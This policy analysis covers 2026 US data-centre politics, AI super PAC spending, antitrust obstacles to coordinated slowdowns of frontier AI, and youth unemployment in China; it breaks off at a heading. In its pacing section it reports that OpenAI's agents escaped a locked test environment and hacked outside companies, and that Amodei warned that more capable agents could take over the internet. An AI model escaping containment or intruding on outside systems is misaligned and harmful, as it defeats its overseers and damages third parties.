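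Concerns about water and land brought people who seldom vote together into the opposition to data centres. Developers need large sites, so they have moved into farming areas, where Levy found conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups on the same side. Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex, in a part of New Mexico that is short of water. An environmental group challenged the state's permits for the project's wells, and a Republican candidate for county office, a water lawyer from a pecan-farming family, said farmers feared for their water rights. Pollution is also a concern, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years.

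Polling from Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) suggests that people combine these complaints into a general judgement about whether a data centre would make their community a better or worse place to live. That judgement predicted support better than any other single factor, including electricity prices.

AI itself seems to add little to the opposition to data centres. Change Research told some respondents that data centres power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store information and process data. Among those told about AI, 55 per cent opposed building more, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

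### The Ratepayer Protection Act and the moratorium bills

Congress responded first on electricity bills. In June 2026 Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 52 votes to 0. It covers new electricity agreements for sites that need at least 100 megawatts. Regulators would have to consider a standard under which the company pays the full cost of the equipment built to serve it and gives financial guarantees before the utility starts building. If regulators adopted that standard, the households in the invented example would pay none of the equipment's cost.

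Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, explains why both parties could support the bill. Regulators would have to hold a proceeding and publish a decision within two years, but they could decide against the standard. Utilities are exempt if their state has already held such a proceeding, which probably exempts utilities in many of the places with the most data centres. Like the freeze resolution that the House passed in 1983, the bill let members show concern while imposing little on anyone. House leaders then scheduled the bill for the last week of business before the election, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote.

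A moratorium on construction would cost the industry far more. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop new AI data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. The bill had no prospect of passing a Republican Congress. Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large data centres that spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

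State governments may now go further than Washington in restricting data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called for a halt to new approvals until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, the state's new Democratic senator, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that could cost Texas about $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In Ohio, 71 per cent of respondents to a Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

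### What the AI super PACs bought

Super PACs are political committees that may spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about regulation.

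Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

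The two networks' largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and favoured regulation.

After that they mostly kept out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The table, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Stan and White, 2026), shows some of the races in which they or their allies did spend. Guardrails Alliance is a separate group that campaigns for stronger regulation.

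| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th House district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
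| Alabama, 2nd House district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Republicans in close races mostly lost, whichever network had backed them. Public First did well in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, and badly in Alabama, where it had supported one. Evans lost even though he had sponsored the bill on electricity costs.

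These races provide little evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because the two networks' advertisements mostly did not mention AI (Curi 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). South Carolina is a partial exception because the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

News reports also gave a larger figure of $250 million, but most of that came from the cryptocurrency industry. That total included more than $64 million spent trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who won the Ohio Senate race. White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The industries could still claim a high success rate because they had also given smaller sums to many candidates who were almost certain to win.

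### Whether data centres moved votes

Democrats gained almost everywhere, so victories by opponents of data centres do not show that data centres were the reason they won. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the strongest supporters of faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But if most of those supporters were Republicans, as seems likely given Trump's position, they would have lost more often in a Democratic year anyway.

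Exit polls are stronger evidence that the issue mattered. In NBC's poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but 90 per cent said the same of government corruption and 89 per cent of the cost of living. Voters in the poll also preferred Democrats on almost every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*).

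People tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether something influenced them. The survey that OpenAI paid for tested this by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33 per cent said yes. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the gap hard to dismiss. In the same survey, 3 per cent named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and in an October NBC poll 3 per cent named them as the country's most important issue.

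Opposition to data centres also crossed party lines, but it did not change how most people voted. In CBS's exit poll, 87 per cent of Democrats, 78 per cent of independents and 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Most of those Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Studies of advertising do not settle the question either. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats whose advertisements emphasised data centres tended to do worse than those whose advertisements did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns may also have used the message most in close races, where margins would have been smaller anyway.

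Climate Power, a group that campaigns on data centres, published a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point lead on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). A lead on an issue does not show that it changed votes. Data centres probably helped Democrats a little by giving voters a visible cause for high prices, and may have decided a few close races, but the wider swing explains most of the result.

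### A mandate for regulation or a vote about bills

Groups that want stricter rules called the election a mandate. Public First described it as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, published *The AI Election* (2026) just before the vote. It counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Democratic campaigns ran such advertisements more than four times as often as Republican ones. Tech Oversight argued that Democrats would betray their promises if they went back to light regulation.

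The count shows what campaign strategists expected to work. It also includes advertisements about surveillance and children's online safety. The most common theme was the cost of living or corruption in Washington.

Lundry calls the result an affordability election in which data centres were the part that voters could see. Voters could reject a data centre directly, which they could not do with grocery prices. Saunders had made a similar point in September, writing that the backlash attached itself to "a utility bill rather than to a technology", though he added that this did not prove frontier safety had no political future. Gardner (2026), in the Cato Institute article *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, separates AI's role in the campaign from the ballot questions and from the effect on later policy. This distinction is useful because people who vote against a substation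 are not voting on how to test AI models.

The polling fits the cost-of-living explanation better. In the survey that OpenAI paid for, 38 per cent said Washington should prioritise the economy in 2027, and 10 per cent said data centres. But 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 per cent who cited data centres. People who feel that companies make decisions without consulting them might also support outside control of AI development.

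A few of the winners care about frontier AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Curi. Manny Rutinel, who defeated Evans in Colorado, sponsored an early state law on AI. They could write bills and question witnesses, but they are a small minority in Congress.

### What the results mean for an agreement with China

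Slower construction limits computing power without a treaty, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warned before the election that more moratoriums could threaten AI investment. But local bans are a poor substitute for a compute cap, because they reduce the number of large sites without controlling what anyone trains there. With cooling and other equipment, one of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a data centre just under Ohio's usual limit of 25 megawatts could hold nearly 18,000 of them. Running continuously, they would reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about 16 hours.

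Companies can also build data centres abroad. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 48 per cent of voters would put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centres went overseas, while 28 per cent would make it easier to build in the United States. If American companies did move their computers abroad, the governments hosting them would also have to accept inspectors, and an agreement between only the United States and China would cover less of the world's computing power.

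Local resistance to data centres could make an agreement easier for the United States to accept and harder for China. An AI company that cannot get permission to build has less to lose from a treaty that limits building, so it may oppose the treaty less. Chinese leaders may see less reason to accept limits of their own if they expect American towns to slow American companies without any concession from China. In Putnam's terms, the outcome without an agreement would get worse for the companies and better for China, which could make the American win-set larger and the Chinese one smaller.

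Democrats will choose the committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027. After the vote, Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Hearings could force companies to reveal how much computing power they have and how they use it, which inspectors under an international agreement would also need to know. The chairs could also refuse to fund federal programmes they disliked, including one to carry out an agreement Trump had signed.

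Ratifying a treaty would not be easy in the new Senate. If all 54 Democrats supported it, it would still need 13 Republicans. If only 83 per cent of them did, the lowest share in the arms control votes that Kreps and colleagues studied, it would need 22. An ordinary congressional-executive agreement would need six Republicans to end debate if the Democrats were united. Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican who voted for the New START arms control treaty in 2010, lost her seat to a Democrat.

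Members of Congress who dislike AI companies may still oppose a deal with China, because they distrust Chinese promises or don't want to give Trump a success. Their voters asked for lower bills and a say over local building, and Congress can offer both without negotiating with another country. A senator who helped pass a strong law on electricity costs could keep a promise to voters without having to defend Chinese inspectors.

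A president who wanted a frontier AI agreement could instead put the two in one bill, offering a binding version of the Ratepayer Protection Act in exchange for accepting a compute cap. Because the companies would pay for the equipment, the electricity measure would need almost no federal spending, and a later Congress could not quietly let it run out of money, as happened with trade assistance. But the companies would have two reasons to fight the bill, and Democrats would have to prefer the package to passing the electricity law alone.

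## Antitrust law and the proposal that AI companies slow down together

In 2026 people inside the AI companies also began asking for limits. They proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier AI without halting it. But companies that agree to slow down together may break American antitrust law, which protects competition. Some companies want Congress to make an exception, and many politicians suspect that their real aim is to protect their profits.

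### From the employee letter to Amodei's plan

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

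A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that they wanted the tools to be ready but were not yet calling for a slowdown, so an executive could sign without delaying any product.

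Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could take over the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers, but argued that an extra year or two now would give researchers time to make models much safer. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

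| Step | What would happen | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check its safety practices | Each company for itself, unless governments require it |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The leading companies, with government support |
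| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek limits that authoritarian governments will also keep | Governments, including China's |

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably to the plan. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination among companies would be "legally challenging".

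In November, Amodei put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of frontier AI development, including how fast AI could improve itself. For example, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

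Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing AI development would mean in practice. Opponents therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might not follow. A voluntary delay, a legal waiting period and a compute cap would each hurt some companies more than others, so a company can support "pacing" without saying which it would accept.

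### Why companies want to act together

If Amodei thinks AI is advancing too fast, Anthropic could simply slow down. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government's permission.

The companies answer that slowing down alone would mostly help their competitors. In this invented example, two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number is what one company gains, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

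| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 6 | 1 |
| This company races | 8 | 4 |

Suppose two AI companies each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 4, although both would get 6 if they slowed down together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. The paper also quotes an essay by the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which predicted that one company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

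The same table also describes a price-fixing cartel. Two airlines that both raise their fares earn more than two that compete, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The companies could value a joint slowdown at 6 because it makes a catastrophe less likely, or because they would spend less on training and could keep charging for their old models. Judges who saw only the agreement and the companies' enthusiasm for it could not tell which reason mattered more.

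### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, so courts usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. If the defendants then show a benefit to competition, the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved it.

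Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without hearing any justification for them. These include price-fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce or sell less. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

The Supreme Court has allowed some exceptions to the rule that agreements to restrict output are illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to limits that American universities had placed on televised football games, because sports teams have to agree on some things before they can play at all. It still struck down the limits. AI companies would find it harder to qualify for the rule of reason, since they can build models without agreeing on anything.

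A safety justification might not help AI companies under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, and it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry could not ask a judge to decide otherwise.

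The result could be different for AI companies. According to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, the Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional standards that it would have condemned outright in other industries. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. The engineers claimed that competition would lead to bad buildings, but their customers could refuse to hire a cheap engineer, whereas nobody can opt out of the effects of an AI system that escapes human control. This is a good argument, but a company would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether the Court accepts it.

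### Why an effective pause is the most exposed

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause, which Felstead examines. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop working on similar models. The developers resume when they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

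| Design | Antitrust risk | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Probably not, since rivals may continue |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Lower than for a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output | More likely |
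| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal per se | Most likely |

A company will pause only if it knows that the others have paused, so a joint pause needs clear commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, inspections and penalties for cheating. Cartels monitor their members and punish cheating for the same reason. A plaintiff could use the agreement's terms to help prove a conspiracy, because they would show exactly what the companies agreed to and how they enforced it.

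Even a company that expected to win an antitrust case might not want to risk one. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If customers showed that an agreed six-month delay had cost them $2 billion, the damages would be $6 billion, and any one of the companies could be liable for all of it. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government does not object to the agreement. Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise the company against joining a coordinated pause.

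The fear of lawsuits also discourages cooperation that would not slow AI development. A Just Security article on antitrust uncertainty blames this fear for American companies' failure to work together against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese laboratories use distillation to stay close behind. The article says the fear has also limited cooperation on the dangers of the models themselves, though it concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also be to blame. Those obstacles would remain even if Congress changed the law.

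### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. They have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on cooperation among competitors, and in February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into the subject, as a comment from the Mercatus Center describes. Felstead wants the agencies to explain in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A group of companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a business review letter whether it intends to sue.

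Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption from antitrust law, and many wanted agency guidance instead. One argued that agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law that new technology has made outdated. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third proposed regulating AI companies directly, saying their behaviour had shown they could not be relied on to reduce the risks themselves.

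Guidance would work well for sharing test results but less well for a pause. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they cannot overrule *Professional Engineers* or stop customers and states from going to court. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the ruling lets the agencies weigh safety against competition.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to create an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors cooperate in ways that competition law otherwise forbids. The bill is S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to put a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes.

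The text of Schiff and Banks' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists the dangers that can justify cooperation. They include:

- theft, copying or development of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that threatens national security;
- help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down;
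- AI that improves itself and so creates a substantial risk of any of these.

Companies could share information about these dangers. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific danger and the scope of the restriction. The table applies the bill to invented cases.

| What the companies do | Exempt? |
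|---|---|
| Share evidence that a model can help design a biological weapon | Yes, if they share it in good faith and only for security |
| Agree to delay training because people might lose control of the new model | Yes, after giving notice |
| Agree to delay a release for safety and also to keep prices high | No, unless the price motive is insubstantial |
| Agree on what to charge customers | No |
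| Agree to slow down in order to save jobs | No, because job losses are not a covered danger |

The exemption is a defence: companies would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. This protects customers, but a company could still spend years in litigation. The bill covers state antitrust laws consistent with the federal ones. It cannot bind European competition authorities, who could investigate an agreement that affected customers in Europe.

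Other parts of the bill favour the companies. The companies would not have to wait for the department to approve their plan, and their agreement would need no outside auditor or end date. The notice would stay secret, so customers might not learn that the companies had agreed to slow down. The bill explicitly bans price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts only in the clause on sharing information. A company that used a joint delay to divide up a market would still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but Congress could remove any doubt by extending the ban to both clauses.

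The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the covered dangers overall. These dangers include Chinese development of AI that threatens American security, so an attorney general who thought a slowdown would help China could try to block it on that ground.

The bill permits the companies to slow down but does not require them to. If one company refused, the others would face the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with only the legal risk removed.

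### The charge of cartel and capture

The companies' best argument is that the government has not dealt with an emergency, and that they say they would be too afraid to slow down together without an exemption. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, they would still have to prove their motives.

Opponents reply that industries seeking antitrust exemptions always have a good reason. According to a speech published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the Antitrust Modernization Commission concluded in 2007 that exempt firms escape "the tough discipline of competition" and that consumers generally bear the cost. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leaders. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking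 permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His doubt is reasonable, because a company that wants strict rules could support a law that sets them, whereas an exemption would let the companies decide how much to slow down and for how long.

Anthropic also has a lot to gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei published his September essay and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Like the nuclear freeze, a slowdown would favour whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant that no company would lose ground to its rivals, but a smaller rival hoping to overtake Anthropic would object to that.

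In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also criticises the proposal for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator whom Anthropic invited in would have no such power. This objection is an argument for a law, which Amodei also asked for in November.

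Sacks has accused the companies of trying to form a cartel and of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers and are known for long queues. The best historical case for this view is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The board was a government agency, so the example counts against a law as well as an exemption, since a body that licensed frontier training runs could protect the existing companies in the same way.

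Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei Wants a 'DMV for AI'*, argues that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei's other demands also fit badly with the theory that he wants a regulator Anthropic can control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to control its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points, as the super PAC Leading the Future does on state laws. These demands don't prove that Amodei's motives are pure, but they would make regulation more expensive for Anthropic.

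Suspicion of the companies crosses party lines. Two Republican senators spoke against an antitrust exemption on 15 September, according to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an exemption to slow down. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah attacked Trump for opposing regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026).

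### The White House and the states

The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also argue that slowing down would help China, and would leave safety to the companies.

The best argument for this position is that a slowdown among companies in democracies would not bind Chinese companies. If the danger comes from careless developers of powerful AI, giving them time to catch up could make everyone less safe, as the Anthropic Institute also warned. The companies understand their own systems better than officials do, and they already have reasons to avoid another incident like OpenAI's. The administration has not opposed every safety measure. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence,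 for example, recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, mainly by controlling chip exports. How much time this provides depends on the size of the lead, which nobody can measure precisely. The administration's position also has an internal problem. If safety is left to the companies and they aren't allowed to agree on limits, each can only slow down alone, and the prisoner's dilemma gives each a reason not to.

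Some state legislators want the companies to agree anyway. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The five legislators had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), those laws mainly require transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The legislators argued that AI was moving faster than governments could respond and that the companies had the expertise and the moral responsibility to act. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would verify it. By Felstead's analysis this is one of the riskiest designs under antitrust law, which the statement does not mention.

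States could offer some antitrust protection. An article listed in ProMarket's *The Role of the State* argues that they can help bring about a slowdown without the federal government. Under a doctrine called state action immunity, companies can restrain competition if a state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what they do, as another speech from the U.S. Department of Justice explains. A state cannot declare private agreements immune without meeting these conditions, and Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity* objects that a California law, AB 1340, tries to do so. California would therefore need officials who could review each limit on AI training and reject the ones that went too far. The state might be able to do this because frontier developers are concentrated there, but the companies could respond by moving their training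 elsewhere.

### What a statute or treaty would change

Most of the antitrust problem disappears if the law requires companies to slow down. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a binding legal mandate is not conspiring with its competitors. A mandate also answers the objection that the companies would be choosing their own limits. A binding frontier AI agreement, carried out through an American law, would have the same advantages for limits that also applied to Chinese companies.

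An informal deal between the American and Chinese presidents would not protect AI companies from antitrust suits. Around 1970 foreign steelmakers agreed, at the State Department's request, to limit their exports to the United States. Consumers Union, an American consumer group, sued, and a federal judge said in 1973 that the president had no power to exempt the arrangement from antitrust law. An appeals court set that part of the ruling aside because the group had dropped its antitrust claim. Congress nevertheless gave the steelmakers immunity in the Trade Act of 1974. AI companies would face the same uncertainty about antitrust law if an American president made a political commitment to China and asked them to carry it out voluntarily.

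Antitrust law thus gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to prefer a binding limit to a voluntary one. They can campaign for it together, because the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly lobby for a law even if it would reduce competition. Their support could make a treaty easier to ratify, as chemical companies' support did for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

But the chemical companies supported a ban on weapons they did not make. Legislators have more reason to doubt a company that asks for limits on itself and its competitors. If an AI company would profit from a slowdown whether or not it made anyone safer, its support does little to reassure Congress that the slowdown is worthwhile, just as a dovish president's signature does little to reassure Congress about an arms treaty.

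The companies could make their support more convincing by accepting terms that a cartel would refuse. Amodei's willingness to keep state laws and lawsuits is a start. Congress could also tax any extra profits the companies earned during a slowdown, or let new competitors catch up to the frontier while the leaders waited. These terms would make the law less attractive to the companies, and some that now support pacing might withdraw their support.

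The Schiff–Banks bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats, who will then control both houses, could write a mandate instead of an exemption. They would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Axios reported in December that Sacks had described Amodei's November plan for legislation as "regulatory capture".

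## Employment, social stability and party control over AI in China

China's leaders have domestic reasons both to be cautious about AI and to advance it. AI could leave many educated young people without work and weaken the Communist Party's control over information, but limiting it could slow economic growth and look like giving in to the United States. Americans who oppose a slowdown because it would help China catch up usually assume that China's leaders want AI to advance as fast as possible.

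### Performance legitimacy and its critics

The Communist Party relies on performance legitimacy, a claim to rule based on results rather than elections. Chinese citizens cannot replace the governing party without changing the political system, as voters in a democracy can, so anger about jobs could become anger at one-party rule. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that bad results discredit authoritarian governments, but that good results also weaken them by removing the reason for having them.

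Critics think scholars rely too much on the idea that the party's support depends on economic growth. In the late 1990s Chinese growth fell sharply and state firms laid off tens of millions of people, yet protests stayed local and the party kept power. The party also has other sources of support, including nationalism. The political scientist Lily Tsai argued in 2021 that many Chinese people value leaders who punish corrupt officials, whether or not the economy does well.

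Legitimacy is also hard to measure, because people may not tell a pollster what they think of the government. In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Measured this way, support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when researchers asked directly.

The party can also influence which results the public sees. After unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure. It resumed in January 2024 with a method that excludes students, which produced a lower rate.

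These objections weaken the claim that a recession would bring down the party, but its leaders may still act as if one could. They had little reason to hide the youth unemployment figure unless they thought it might hurt them. A forthcoming book by Jessica Chen Weiss, a specialist on Chinese politics at Johns Hopkins University, examines how such insecurity shapes foreign policy, according to Stanford FSI's *A World Safe for Autocracy*.

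### Unemployment among the young

Youth unemployment is high again, even under the new method. The August figures below come from *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026), and the October figures come from *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (TMTPost, 2026).

| Urban unemployment rate | July 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16 to 24, without students | 17.9% | 18.9% | 17.2% |
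| Ages 25 to 29, without students | 7.2% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Ages 30 to 59 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All ages | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The youth unemployment rate in August equalled the highest since the method for measuring it changed. The statistics bureau attributed this to graduates who start looking for work each summer. The rate fell in the autumn, but in October more than one in six young people in the urban labour force still had no job.

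The government can meet its employment target even when many young people are out of work, because workers aged 30 to 59 make up most of the labour force and have a low unemployment rate. For 2026, it aims to keep the overall urban unemployment rate at around 5.5 per cent and create more than 12 million urban jobs, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The party has reason to worry about young people in particular, since students led the protests of 1989.

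Official figures do not show how much of this unemployment AI has caused. The youth rate was above 20 per cent in 2023, before employers could hand much work to AI, and a weak economy explains at least part of it. AI has also created some jobs. New AI-related advertisements on Maimai, a Chinese recruitment site, rose by 789 per cent in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. An increase that large suggests there were few to begin with, and many of the jobs require technical skills that most graduates lack.

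### "AI Plus" and the October guidelines

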